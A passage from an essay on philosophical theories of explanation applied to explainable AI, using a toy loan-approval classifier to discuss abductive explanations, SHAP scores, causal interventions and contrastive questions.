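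Kaplan's repair required C to be a list of true simple facts joined by "and". In 1963 Jaegwon Kim proposed instead that, when C is written as a list of statements joined by "and", E must not entail any of them. In the argument about the moon, C splits into "if the moon is no faster than light, the system refused Ana" and "if Ana did not apply, the system refused Ana". Both follow from the refusal, so Kim's rule excludes the argument. Salmon regarded the problem as a technical defect that technical changes could fix. But *Kim on Deductive Explanation* (1970) showed that a very similar trick works against Kim's rule.

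Neither repair excludes the letter about northern applicants. "Ana's income is insufficient and she lives in the north" is a list of simple, true facts, and the refusal entails neither of them. Kaplan even required that if a theory explains a fact, so does any theory from which we can derive the first one, whatever else the stronger theory contains. Salmon thought technical devices could also block the pills and the hexed salt. But a rule that merely excludes the known counterexamples would not explain what makes a premise relevant.

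### Removing premises until the deduction would fail

In *Depth* (2008), the philosopher Michael Strevens proposes a way to remove irrelevant premises. He starts with a causal model of an event, a set of true statements that entails the event in a way that follows the actual causal process. He then removes statements, or makes them less specific, as long as the model still entails the event. The remaining statements describe what made a difference to the event, and they are the explanation.

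A causal model of the dissolving salt might include the chemistry of salt and water, the waving of the wand, and the exact volume of water, 230 millilitres. If we remove the wand and replace "230 millilitres of water" with "enough water", the model still entails that the salt dissolves, but we can't remove the water altogether.

We can remove the spell only because the model contains the chemistry. If our only law were "all hexed salt dissolves", removing the spell would make the deduction invalid. Strevens avoids this problem by requiring the entailment to follow the causal process, in which the spell has no part. His remedy therefore needs an account of causation, which Hempel had hoped to do without.

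Strevens also needs a limit on how far the premises can be weakened. The least specific statement that still guarantees Ana's refusal is "either her income is insufficient, or her debt is high and her employment is short". This is also true of Carla, and neither of them can learn from it which obstacle she faced. Strevens therefore requires a model to be cohesive, meaning roughly that the same kind of causal process must produce the event in every case where the model is true.

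### Abductive explanations of classifiers

Computer scientists have developed a similar procedure for classifiers. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a short account of it. They start with one input and the classifier's output for it. A set of features is sufficient if every possible input that has the same values for those features gets the same output:

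```
for every input x:
  if x agrees with the applicant on every feature in the set,
  then output(x) = output(applicant)
```

All the features together are always sufficient. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we drop any feature. For Ana, insufficient income and a northern postcode form a sufficient set, but not an abductive explanation, because we can drop the postcode.

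This is a DN explanation without irrelevant antecedent conditions. The classifier's complete rule is the law, the listed feature values are the antecedent conditions, and the decision follows from the two together. Because the law is fixed, nobody can hide an irrelevant detail in it, as the bank did with "from the north" in its letter.

The standard way to find an abductive explanation is a deletion algorithm. It begins with all of the applicant's feature values fixed and goes through the features one at a time:

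1. Free one feature, so that it can take any value.
2. Ask a solver whether any input that agrees with the remaining fixed values gets a different decision. (A solver is a program that searches for a solution to a set of logical or numerical constraints, or proves that none exists.)
3. If there is no such input, drop the feature for good. If there is one, fix the feature again and keep it.

The table shows what happens when we run the algorithm on Ana's application in two different orders.

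| Order | Feature freed | Values still fixed | Can the decision change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | postcode | income insufficient, debt high, employment short | no | drop |
| A | income | debt high, employment short | no | drop |
| A | debt | employment short | yes, with sufficient income and low debt | keep |
| A | employment | debt high | yes, with sufficient income and long employment | keep |
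| B | postcode | income insufficient, debt high, employment short | no | drop |
| B | debt | income insufficient, employment short | no | drop |
| B | employment | income insufficient | no | drop |
| B | income | none | yes, with the values that Ben has | keep |

Removing premises in order A leaves high debt and short employment, and removing them in order B leaves insufficient income. Both explanations are correct, since each guarantees the refusal and contains nothing superfluous. Ana's case resembles Hempel's copper rod, which got longer because someone both heated and stretched it.

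The features that survived were the ones the algorithm tested last. By then it had already dropped the features that could have replaced them, so whoever chooses the order can influence which explanation the algorithm gives. Suppose another bank refuses everyone with insufficient income and everyone from the north. For an applicant to whom both rules apply, either fact is a complete abductive explanation. If the bank always tests the postcode first, its letters to such applicants will always cite income, truthfully, but hide the discrimination.

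One remedy is to compute all the abductive explanations of a decision. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it occurs in at least one of them. In Ana's case, income, debt and employment are relevant and the postcode is not, whereas at the discriminating bank the postcode would be. An auditor who wants to know if an irrelevant-looking feature could have determined a decision should therefore ask about relevance, and not rely on a single explanation. (Contrastive explanations, which list features whose change could have altered the decision, contain exactly the same relevant features.)

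### Looking for the shortest explanation

An explanation with no removable features need not be the shortest one. For example, "debt high, employment short" contains two features, while "income insufficient" contains one. Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, argue that people find shorter explanations easier to check and act on, but finding the shortest explanation is generally harder than finding one with no removable features.

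Finding the shortest explanation is easy for a linear model, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. The single unit that reproduces the loan rule is a linear model. Ana's total is −1, and approval requires at least 2. Freeing her postcode can't change the total, but freeing her debt or employment could raise it by 1 each, and freeing her income could raise it by 2. To keep the explanation short, we free the features with the smallest effects first. Freeing postcode, debt and employment together could raise her total only to 1, which is too low for approval. Freeing income as well could raise it to 3, so income has to stay. The shortest explanation is therefore "income insufficient". The main computation is sorting the features by their effects, which a computer can do quickly even for thousands of them.

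Fernandes and Rocha extend this method to systems that can decline to decide. A bank might refer applicants to a member of staff if their totals are close to the threshold. An explanation of a referral has to guarantee that the total could neither rise far enough for an approval nor fall far enough for a refusal, so it tends to be longer. Finding the shortest one, as they formulate the task, is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. On ten public datasets, however, their program was faster than an older one that didn't guarantee the shortest explanation. It was also much faster than the anchors method, whose explanations were shorter but didn't always guarantee the decision.

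### How large a network the method can handle

Fast algorithms can find an abductive explanation for decision trees and some other classifiers, but the problem is hard for random forests and neural networks. The loan system has only 16 possible inputs, so a solver could try them all. A network with 300 yes/no features would have more possible inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the solver would have to analyze the network's structure instead. The deletion algorithm runs the solver once for every feature.

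Freeing many features at once would save time, but testing each one separately doesn't show that this is safe. If we free only Ana's income, the system must still refuse her, and the same is true if we free only her debt. If we free both, the input could have sufficient income and low debt, and the system would approve it.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees features in groups. The program computes linear limits that the network's output cannot exceed, then adds up the largest possible effects of a group of features, much as we did for Ana's total. If the sum is too small to change the decision, the program frees the whole group. Because the limits are loose, it may keep features it could have freed, so a slower, exact method checks the remaining ones.

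They tested FAME on four networks, two that recognize handwritten digits and two that recognize traffic signs. Here are the average results, compared with VERIX+, the best earlier method:

| Network | VERIX+ alone | FAME followed by VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|
| digits, fully connected | 280 features, 14 seconds | 224 features, 14 seconds |
| digits, convolutional | 160 features, 57 seconds | 114 features, 34 seconds |
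| signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56 seconds | 333 features, 9 seconds |
| signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 seconds | 322 features, 138 seconds |

(A convolutional network scans an image with small filters. In a fully connected one, every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer.)

FAME gave shorter explanations for three of the networks and longer ones for the fourth. All four are tiny; the largest has about 31,000 weights, compared with about 11 million in the mammogram network that Erasmus and colleagues discussed. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced explanations for a small residual network, a deeper design in which some connections skip layers. They believe these are the first formal explanations of a network this complex, but they note that the limits become looser as networks get deeper.

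The guarantees are also weaker than the one for Ana. When FAME frees a pixel in an image of a digit, the pixel can change by at most 0.05, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. For traffic signs the limit is 0.01. An explanation with 224 of a digit's 784 pixels therefore has a further premise, that each of the other 560 pixels is within 0.05 of its original value. If no change this small could alter the network's answer, the list of pixels is empty. An empty list would show that the decision is stable, but would hardly explain why the network classified the image as a seven. The averages in the table leave such images out.

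### Inputs that could never occur

The definition of an abductive explanation covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. Suppose the bank's form marks debt as high for anyone employed for less than two years. Then no application can combine short employment with low debt. The usual explanation of Carla's refusal is high debt and short employment, but short employment alone is now enough to guarantee the refusal, because it always comes with high debt.

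To get this shorter explanation, we give the solver the constraint "if employment is short, debt is high", so that it excludes inputs that violate the constraint. If we leave the constraint out, the explanation is still true but longer than necessary. Adding a constraint that has exceptions is a more serious mistake, because the explanation's premises may then not always lead to a refusal.

The constraint therefore acts as an additional law, so it has to be more than a coincidence in the bank's records, such as the fact that every member of a school board is bald. This matters for a faster variant, described by Létoffé and colleagues, in which the program checks the guarantee only against a sample of inputs, such as the model's training data. A sample of real applicants leaves out many possible applicants as well as the impossible ones. If nobody in the sample has both short employment and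 low debt, the program will report that short employment alone explains Carla's refusal, even though the model might approve a later applicant with that combination.

The shorter explanation omits part of the rule, even when the constraint is true. If Carla learns only that her employment is too short, she won't know that the rule also considers debt. The constraint belongs in the explanation unless she can be expected to know it.

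### Importance scores for irrelevant features

Many developers prefer to give each feature a score for its importance. The best-known tool for this is SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort fairly. If we reveal an applicant's features one at a time, the expected output starts at the average over all inputs and changes with each feature we reveal. A feature's SHAP score is the average change it produces over all the orders in which we could reveal the features.

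Létoffé and colleagues show that these scores can badly mislead. In one example, a model has two features, each either 0 or 1. If feature 1 is 1, the output is always 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is −1/2 or 3/2, depending on feature 2. They ask why the output is 1 when both features are 1. Feature 1 alone guarantees this output, so feature 2 is irrelevant.

The average output over all four inputs is 3/4. It is 1 if we know only that feature 1 is 1, and 5/4 if we know only that feature 2 is 1. The scores are:

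```
feature 1:  1/2 × (1 − 3/4)   + 1/2 × (1 − 5/4) = 0
feature 2:  1/2 × (5/4 − 3/4) + 1/2 × (1 − 1)   = 1/4
```

The feature that guarantees the output gets a score of 0, because revealing it raises the expected output in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other. The irrelevant feature gets 1/4. Létoffé and colleagues describe the same problem in models with continuous inputs and outputs, so it isn't limited to small tables.

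Their proposed correction keeps the Shapley value but changes what it divides up. A set of features is now worth 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 if it does not. A feature then gets a score of 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. We can compute both kinds of score for the loan system, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0 and treating all 16 inputs as equally likely:

| Feature | Ana, SHAP | Ana, corrected | Carla, SHAP | Carla, corrected |
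|---|---|---|---|---|
| income | 0.21 | 0.67 | −0.21 | 0 |
| debt | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| employment | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| postcode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For Ana, both methods rank the features in the same order. For Carla, SHAP gives income a score of −0.21, although her income appears in no abductive explanation of her refusal. A defender of SHAP could reply that this score is informative, because Carla's sufficient income made a refusal less likely than it is for applicants in general, and she may want to know that it counted in her favor. On this view, SHAP has a different purpose, which is to measure how each fact shifts our expectations.

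That is a reasonable defense of Carla's scores, but not of the scores in the two-feature example. Someone who reads that feature 1 has an importance of 0 will conclude that it didn't matter, when it was the only feature that did. A score that averages over orders can be 0 both for a feature without influence and for one whose influences cancel out.

Létoffé and colleagues also compared the two methods' rankings on 11 datasets, concentrating on the highest-ranked features. Their measure of agreement runs from 0 for rankings with nothing in common to 1 for identical rankings. Average agreement ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a dataset about irises. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the irises but fair for most of the larger datasets. However, the comparison doesn't show that the corrected scores describe the models accurately.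 For complex models, their tool checks guarantees only against a sample of inputs, so its scores depend on which inputs are sampled.

### Pixels and word fragments

Even an exact guarantee may not give people an explanation they can use. The antecedent conditions in Ana's case are facts such as "income insufficient", which she understands and can check. For an image of a seven, they are statements that one pixel has a brightness of 0.83, another 0.12, and so on for more than a hundred pixels. The network's answer follows from this list, and every pixel on it is needed, but nobody who reads it would expect a seven.

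A picture of the selected pixels may help if they trace the horizontal bar of the digit. But neighboring pixels often carry much the same information, so the algorithm can drop one and keep the other only because of the order in which it tested them, and the pattern we see may partly reflect that order. "It has a horizontal bar at the top" would be a much better antecedent condition, but it isn't one of the network's input features, and many different sets of pixels could make it true.

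The same problem arises with language models, whose inputs are words and word fragments. Suppose a bank gives a language model a description of Carla's finances, and the model refuses her loan. An abductive explanation would be a set of fragments that guarantees the refusal whatever fills the other positions. The fragments "debt" and "high" would hardly be enough, since the rest of the text could include "is not" or "approve this application anyway". To rule out all such texts, we would probably have to fix most of the description, so the explanation would be little more than a copy of it.

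## The direction of explanation and the role of causes

Even a deduction with no superfluous premises can fail to explain its conclusion. The best-known example is a flagpole, which Salmon credits to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. A 30-foot flagpole stands on level ground, and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so we can calculate the shadow from the pole or the pole from the shadow:

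```
shadow = height / tan(angle) = 30 / 0.577 = 52 feet
height = shadow × tan(angle) = 52 × 0.577 = 30 feet
```

The height of a 30-foot pole and the angle of the sun explain why the pole's shadow is 52 feet long. Deducing the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle uses the same law and meets all four of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, but the shadow is not the reason the pole is 30 feet tall.

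The loan system allows the same kind of backward deduction. The rule, Carla's sufficient income and the bank's refusal together imply that her debt is high and her employment short. A consumer adviser could use this deduction to find out about Carla's finances, but the refusal didn't cause her debt.

Requiring the premises to describe facts earlier than the event being explained would stop us from explaining a lunar eclipse by the positions of the earth, sun and moon a week afterwards. Hempel considered this requirement but did not add it. It would not be enough, since a barometer falls before a storm but doesn't explain it, and a flagpole and its shadow exist at the same time.

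Bromberger proposed a special form of law to distinguish explanations from backward deductions. A pendulum's length explains its period, the time it takes to swing back and forth, but not vice versa. He noticed that "no pendulum has this period unless its string has this length" is true, while "no pendulum has a string of this length unless it has this period" is false, because a pendulum can hang still. But this difference disappears if we consider only swinging pendulums. Similarly, no applicant with sufficient income has both high debt and short employment unless the system refuses them, so Bromberger's test seems to allow the backward deduction about Carla. Salmon reports that Paul Teller showed in 1974 that the proposal fails even for the cases it was meant to cover.

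The obvious answer is that the pole causes the shadow, not the other way around. Hempel could not simply say this, because he wanted to analyze causes in terms of laws, and the law about light works in both directions.

### Kitcher's argument patterns

In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, Philip Kitcher (1989) tried to solve the problem without assuming anything about causes. He argued that a deduction explains its conclusion only if it belongs to the set of deductions that best unifies our beliefs, so we can't judge it on its own. That set is roughly the one that yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns of argument. The patterns must also be strict enough that deductions with the same pattern are genuinely alike.

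We normally explain an object's size by how it came into being and what has happened to it since. This pattern works for flagpoles, mountains, stars and organisms. Adding a second pattern that derives sizes from shadows would give us no new conclusions, and using only the shadow pattern would lose some, because objects in the dark cast no shadow. Kitcher excludes hexed salt in the same way, since the chemistry that covers all salt makes a pattern for hexed salt unnecessary.

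Kitcher considers the reply that an object in the dark still has a disposition to cast a shadow if someone shines a light on it. To derive the size of an embryo's gut lining, we would need its disposition to cast a shadow after someone had unrolled it. For a DNA molecule, we would need a disposition that involves coating and irradiating it. He answers that these dispositions have so little in common that treating them as a single property disguises many patterns as one.

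Kitcher's account also gives the right result for Carla. With the loan rule, we can derive a decision from any applicant's answers, but the reverse pattern lets us derive much less. For example, if we know only that the system refused Ana and that her income is insufficient, we can't deduce anything about her debt or employment.

Kitcher's theory keeps more of Hempel's than the other main alternatives do. It still treats explanations as deductions and causation as something to analyze rather than assume. In his view, we say that the pole causes the shadow because the deductions that best unify our beliefs run from poles to shadows. Individuals learn such causal claims from their community rather than working them out for themselves.

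The strongest objection concerns physical laws that work equally well forward and backward in time. In 1992 Eric Barnes pointed out that we can use Newton's laws to derive the planets' future positions from their present ones, or their present positions from their future ones. Both patterns of derivation use the same laws and the same kinds of facts, and yield the same number of conclusions, so they are equally unified. But we think the present positions explain the future ones and not the reverse.

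Sansom and Shields (2018) defend Kitcher against such objections in *Asymmetry in the unificationist theory of causal explanation*. They argue that the critics wrongly assume we can know the direction of explanation without empirical evidence. Fundamental physics may turn out to have no such direction. But Kitcher wanted to derive our ordinary judgments about causes from unification, and in this case counting patterns doesn't produce them.

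### Processes that carry a mark

Salmon, who had once hoped to capture causation through statistics, proposed in 1984 that we explain an event by tracing the physical processes that lead up to it. A causal process is one that can carry a mark, as a moving baseball carries a scuff. A moving shadow is not a causal process, because if someone distorts it by holding an object in the light, the distortion doesn't travel on with the shadow. Causal processes interact when they meet and change each other, as when two cars collide and dent each other.

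Sunlight can carry a mark, such as the color it picks up from a red filter. The light travels past the pole to the ground, and nothing comparable travels from the shadow to the pole, so the pole explains the shadow and not the other way around.

Salmon's causal account retains little of the deductive theory. As in his earlier statistical-relevance model, an explanation is not an argument. Like Hempel, Salmon did not want to take causes for granted, but his definition of a causal process relied on claims about what would happen if someone marked the process. He later replaced marks with conserved quantities, such as momentum and electric charge.

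Christopher Hitchcock raised the most damaging objection to Salmon's account in 1995. A billiard ball carries a chalk mark from the cue as well as its momentum, but only the momentum helps to explain where the balls go after a collision. The account gives no way to tell which one matters. The same problem arises with the single unit that reproduces the loan rule. The computer reads Carla's postcode, multiplies it by 0 and adds the result to her total. A physical process therefore connects her postcode to the decision, although no postcode could have changed it.

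In 1997 Salmon conceded that an explanation needs statistical relevance as well as connecting processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this is enough, because different causal claims can imply the same statistics and tracing the processes won't always show which is true. It also questions how the account applies to a gas. Physicists explain the pressure of a mole of gas without tracing the path of any of its roughly 6 × 10²³ molecules.

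### Changing one factor from outside

In James Woodward's account, whether one thing explains another depends on what would happen to the second if someone changed the first. Sawing ten feet off the flagpole would shorten its shadow, but shortening the shadow by lighting up its far end wouldn't change the pole's height. So the pole's height explains the shadow's length, but not the reverse.

Woodward calls such a change an intervention. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, quotes his definition, which has four conditions:

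- The intervention changes the factor in question.
- It overrides whatever normally determines that factor.
- It affects the outcome only by way of that factor.
- It is statistically independent of other causes of the outcome.

An explanation consists of a factor's actual value and a generalization that connects the factor with the outcome. The generalization must give the right result for the actual case and for at least one intervention that would have changed the outcome. The loan rule passes this test because it correctly implies that the system refused Carla and would have approved her if someone had changed her recorded debt to low. The backward deduction from refusal to debt fails because Carla would still owe the same amount if a manager overruled the refusal.

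Woodward's account keeps much of Hempel's scheme, including the general premise, the particular facts and the step from them to the outcome. But the general premise doesn't have to be a law. It only has to remain true under some changes to the factors it mentions, so it can have exceptions, apply to a single place or stop being true next year. Woodward can therefore accept explanations that use Mendel's law of segregation, even if its exceptions mean it isn't strictly a law.

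This also resolves most of the difficulty about whether the loan rule is a law. The rule mentions one particular bank and may be false after the next software update, but it gives information about what the system would do if someone changed Carla's answers. The generalization about the bald school board gives no such information, so it still doesn't explain anyone's baldness.

Hempel would probably have objected that Woodward's account is circular. An intervention is itself a cause, and its definition mentions other causes, so Woodward hasn't analyzed causation in other terms. That is true, and it matters to anyone who shares Hempel's aim, but we can still use the account. An engineer can be sure that she has changed only Carla's recorded debt before she knows whether debt affects the decision, and she can then run the system to find out.

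Buijsman and other philosophers applied Woodward's framework to machine learning. On this approach, an explanation is deeper if it correctly answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. "If your debt had been low, the system would have approved you" answers one such question for Carla, while the full rule answers such questions for all 16 possible inputs. A generalization that also holds for other systems is deeper still.

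The terms of an explanation should also be general, but without alternatives that had no part in the case. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet card. "The card was red" is a deeper explanation than "the card was scarlet" because it also covers crimson cards. "The card was red or someone tickled the pigeon" might cover even more cases, but it is a worse explanation because nobody tickled the pigeon.

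### Causes of the decision and causes in the world

If a clerk changes Ben's recorded income from sufficient to insufficient, the system refuses him instead of approving him. His recorded income is therefore a cause of the decision, whether or not a higher income causes people to repay their loans. Páez likewise distinguishes finding what caused a model's prediction from using a model to discover causes in the world.

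The explanation of an output can even run in the opposite direction from the explanation of the fact it reports. Suppose a surveyor's program calculates the heights of flagpoles from their shadows. It gives a height of 30 feet because someone entered a shadow of 52 feet and an angle of 30 degrees. The shadow explains the output, but it doesn't explain the pole's height. Many medical classifiers similarly infer diseases from the symptoms those diseases cause.

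Changing an applicant's record can also have a different effect from changing the applicant's circumstances. Suppose the system refuses an applicant with insufficient income, high debt and long employment. If a clerk changed only the recorded income, the system would approve the loan. But if the applicant earned more by moving to a new job, their length of employment would be short, and the system would refuse again. The new job is not an intervention on income in Woodward's sense, because it also affects the decision through length of employment. Anyone who advises applicants on how to change a decision has to allow for such side effects.

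Some causes of a system's behavior lie in its training. Buijsman describes facial recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin because most of the training images showed people with light skin. When developers made the data more representative, the gap in accuracy shrank significantly.

### Altering values inside a network

Researchers can also intervene on a network's internal values. The single loan unit has no internal stages to alter, but we can build the same rule from two units. Unit H subtracts employment from debt and outputs 1 if the result is at least 1, which happens only when debt is high and employment is short. Otherwise it outputs 0. The output unit subtracts H's output from income and approves the loan if the result is at least 1.

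To test whether H led to Carla's refusal, we run the system on her application, change H from 1 to 0, and let the output unit compute its result. The result is 1 − 0 = 1, so the system approves her. Now suppose the network has another unit that is active for every applicant from the north, but the output unit gives it a weight of 0. We could predict that unit's activity perfectly, but changing it would never change a decision. OpenAI ran an experiment of this general kind in 2023, when it checked its descriptions of neurons by replacing their real activity with predicted activity. Buijsman also cites tools by Geiger and colleagues that apply methods from causal inference to machine learning models.

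Such experiments can mislead if they create values that never occur. If we set H to −1 for Ana, the output unit gets 0 + 1 = 1 and approves her, although no change to her debt or employment could have had this effect.

They can also miss real causes. If we change Ana's H from 1 to 0, she still has insufficient income and the system refuses her. If we change only her income, H is still 1 and the system refuses her again. By these two tests, neither her income nor H caused the refusal.

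The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with cases like this in 2005. *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, by Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, summarizes Halpern and Pearl's solution. A factor counts as a cause if changing it would change the outcome while we hold certain other factors fixed, possibly at values they did not actually have. If we hold Ana's debt low, changing her income changes the decision, so her insufficient income is a cause. Her high debt and short employment are also causes, but her postcode is not.

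Halpern and Pearl then define an explanation relative to what a person knows, as Gärdenfors had done. Something explains an event to a person under four conditions:

1. The person knows that the event happened.
2. In every situation the person considers possible and in which the explanation is true, it is a cause of the event.
3. No smaller part of the explanation meets the second condition.
4. The person doesn't already know that the explanation is true.

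Suppose a clerk knows the rule and knows that the system refused Ana, but hasn't seen her file. Ten inputs are possible given what the clerk knows. In eight of them, her insufficient income is a cause of the refusal, and in the other two her income is sufficient. "Her income is insufficient" therefore explains the refusal to the clerk.

The fourth condition is doubtful. In an example that Harding and colleagues discuss, Bob knows that a house had a thatched roof and that it hadn't rained recently, but he doesn't know what makes houses catch fire. If he asks why this one burned, "it had a thatched roof" seems the best answer, although he already knew that. Ana is in the same position if she knows what she earns but has never seen the bank's rule. One could reply that she still learns something new, the connection between her income and the refusal. Harding and colleagues think that requirements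 such as novelty should follow from a theory of how explanations help the listener, instead of being part of the definition.

### Whether a network has causes in it

Páez denies that a neural network contains any causes. Erasmus and colleagues applied Salmon's account to networks by treating the operations of each layer as causal processes and the signals between units as causal interactions. Páez calls this talk of causes "purely analogical" because the units exchange numbers, not physical quantities. There are real causes in the computer's circuits, but he thinks they don't help, since nobody can match them to the network's mathematical operations and each run may use different circuits.

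Buijsman agrees that a network is a mathematical object. He regards it as software, which he takes to be an abstract specification that many different computers can carry out. If a faulty chip led one computer to approve Carla, we would say the computer had made an error, not that the loan rule had changed.

However, he argues that most of Woodward's account still applies. If we replace "cause" with a wider notion of dependence in the definition of an intervention, a change to Carla's recorded debt still counts as an intervention. Páez finds an account like Woodward's more natural for networks than Salmon's, though he thinks it has problems too.

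If explanation doesn't depend on causes, we need another way to account for its direction. Some philosophers have suggested that dependence runs only one way, because a given input fixes the output while many different inputs could have produced the same output. Marc Lange objects that we can make backward claims, from output to input, definite by adding detail. If a stone broke a window, it may well be true that if the window hadn't broken, nobody would have thrown the stone. Buijsman adds that some programs calculate the smallest change to an input that would lead to a desired output, which gives us a definite backward claim about a classifier.

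His own answer is that programs run in a fixed order. The system reads Carla's debt before it calculates the decision about her, so the decision can't affect the debt the system has already read. If someone overwrote the decision at the last moment, the recorded debt would stay the same.

This is a good answer, but it relies on causes again, because only a physical computer runs anything. Buijsman accepts that we can rely on causation in the computers that run the software. It seems simpler to say that Carla is asking about a particular event, the refusal of her loan by a bank's computer, and that one of its causes was the entry for her debt. Páez's point about circuits doesn't undermine this, because the entry has the same effect whichever circuits store it, just as a gas would have the same pressure if its molecules had taken different paths.

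Still, a list of causes may not answer everything an applicant wants to know. Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, imagines a job applicant, Nora, whom an algorithm has rejected. Nora may want to know which of her features caused the rejection, what the algorithm was designed to optimize (such as how long employees stay), and what statistical assumptions went into its training. Kasirzadeh counts the goal and the assumptions as non-causal parts of the explanation. But many such parts seem to fit Woodward's account, since the designers could have chosen a different goal, and the algorithm might then have accepted Nora.

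A mathematical theorem is different because nobody could have made it false. Buijsman's example is a theorem about fairness. Suppose that 80% of northern applicants would repay a loan, but only 60% of other applicants would. A bank wants to approve the same proportion of each group overall, of those in each group who would repay, and of those who wouldn't. If it approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, it approves 76% of the northerners and 62% of the others. The overall proportions match only if the bank approves those who would repay and those who wouldn't at the same rate, and then its decisions have nothing to do with who repays.

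This explains why the bank can't meet all three aims. But no change to its software would let it meet them all, and the order in which a program runs doesn't give the explanation its direction. Buijsman concludes that direction has different sources in different cases. Kitcher's account might supply a source here, because he found similar asymmetries in pure mathematics. A group is a set with an operation similar to multiplication. Mathematicians can prove from the usual axioms for groups that division always has exactly one result. For finite groups they can also work backward from this fact to the axioms, but they regard the axioms as more fundamental. Kitcher's reason is that only the proof from the axioms also covers infinite groups.

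## Contrastive questions and what the person asking is owed

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen thought that even the direction of an explanation can depend on what someone is asking. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he imagined a man who killed the woman he loved and built a tower on the spot, just tall enough for its shadow to reach, at every sunset, the terrace where he had first declared his love. A visitor who asks why the tower is that tall will hear about the shadow. Critics answer that the man's wish for the shadow, which came before the tower, explains the height. They seem to be right about the tower. But van Fraassen's broader idea, that we can't judge an explanation until we know which question it answers, matters to anyone who has to write to Ana.

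### Refused rather than approved, or Ana rather than Ben

In van Fraassen's analysis, a why-question has three parts:

- a topic, which is the fact that someone wants explained
- a set of alternatives, which contains the topic and whatever might have been true instead
- a relation of relevance, which determines what kind of reason counts as an answer.

The same words can therefore express different questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" might ask why Adam ate it and not someone else, why he ate the apple and not another fruit, or why he ate it instead of throwing it away. "Why did the system refuse Ana?" is ambiguous in the same way:

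| What the question means | Answer |
|---|---|
| refused her, rather than approved her | Her income is insufficient. (Or: her debt is high and her employment is short.) |
| refused Ana, rather than Ben | Her income is insufficient and her employment is short, while his income is sufficient and his employment is long. |
| the system, rather than a member of staff | The bank leaves small loans to its software. |

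Ana's high debt can be part of an answer to the question in the first row. It can't help explain why the system refused her rather than Ben, because his debt is high too. If she asks why the system refused her rather than Carla, the bank should correct her instead of answering, since the system refused them both.

The relation of relevance covers a further ambiguity. *Explanation from Specification* (Naik and Turán, 2020) quotes a summary of van Fraassen's view, according to which someone who asks "why" may want causes, a justification, a purpose, a motive or a function. If Ana wants a justification, even a perfect account of how the software processed her data won't answer her question.

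Hempel's theory doesn't mention alternatives, but it can answer many contrastive questions. The deduction of Ana's refusal already explains why the system refused her rather than approving her, because the system gives each applicant only one decision. To explain why it refused her rather than Ben, we can compare her deduction with the one for his approval and look for the premises that differ. The philosopher John Worrall argued that contrasts have no place in scientific explanation, and that van Fraassen's contexts and relevance relations make the theory needlessly complex. According to Naik and Turán, Peter Lipton answered the point about contrasts. They partly agree with Worrall about the complexity, since the non-classical logics used for such reasoning often require too much computation.

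A more serious objection is that the analysis lets almost anything count as relevant. In 1987 Kitcher and Salmon imagined someone who asks why President Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day, and who accepts only the influence of the stars as a relevant kind of reason. A true description of the sky at Kennedy's birth then counts as an answer. Any true statement can be turned into an answer by choosing a relation that makes it relevant. A bank could tell Ana that it refused her because she applied on a Tuesday, and this would count as an answer if the day of application were chosen as the relevant kind of reason.

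Van Fraassen could reply that, on his account, a scientific explanation must draw on accepted science, which doesn't include astrology. This rules out explanations that appeal to the stars, but we still have to find out which relations science accepts as explanatory. Hempel's critics had already raised this question with their examples of hexed salt and birth control pills.

Naik and Turán suggest a practical solution: the users of an AI system specify what kind of reason they want before anyone builds software to explain it. For example, a chemist might want to know which part of a molecule led a network to classify it as it did. Naik and Turán admit that this postpones the problem. Their solution may work for chemists, who already agree on what a relevant part of a molecule is. A bank and a refused applicant may want different kinds of reason, and the bank pays for the software. But once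 the bank and the applicant agree that they want to know what determined the decision, the loan rule settles which facts are relevant, and the day of the week isn't one of them.

### What people expect from each other

Research outside philosophy supports van Fraassen's view. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. He complained that AI researchers mostly rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although the experts who understand a system best are poorly placed to judge what helps everyone else.

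Miller drew four main conclusions. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they don't mention the alternative, which he calls the foil. They rarely expect the complete cause, and pick one or two causes out of a possibly infinite number. They find statistics unsatisfying unless a causal explanation comes with them. Explaining is also a social activity, in which the speaker considers what the listener already believes.

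An experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1982 shows how people select causes. Participants read about a Mr. Jones, who dies in a collision on his way home from work. In one version he leaves at the usual time but takes an unusual route, and in another he takes his usual route but leaves early. When participants had to complete the sentence "If only...", they tended to change whatever was unusual, although either a different route or a different time would have saved him in both versions.

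In a 2007 study, Tania Lombrozo told participants about aliens with two symptoms. Either one disease had caused both symptoms, or two diseases had caused one each. Many participants preferred the single disease even when the figures they were given made two diseases more probable.

Findings like these are a good guide to what people will accept as an explanation, but not to whether the explanation is true or complete. Lombrozo's participants sometimes chose the simpler explanation even when it was less likely to be correct. Suppose nearly all the bank's applicants with high debt have been in their jobs for years. Carla's short employment is then the unusual fact, and most people would probably name it as the reason for her refusal. A letter that mentions only her employment would sound natural to her, although it leaves out her debt.

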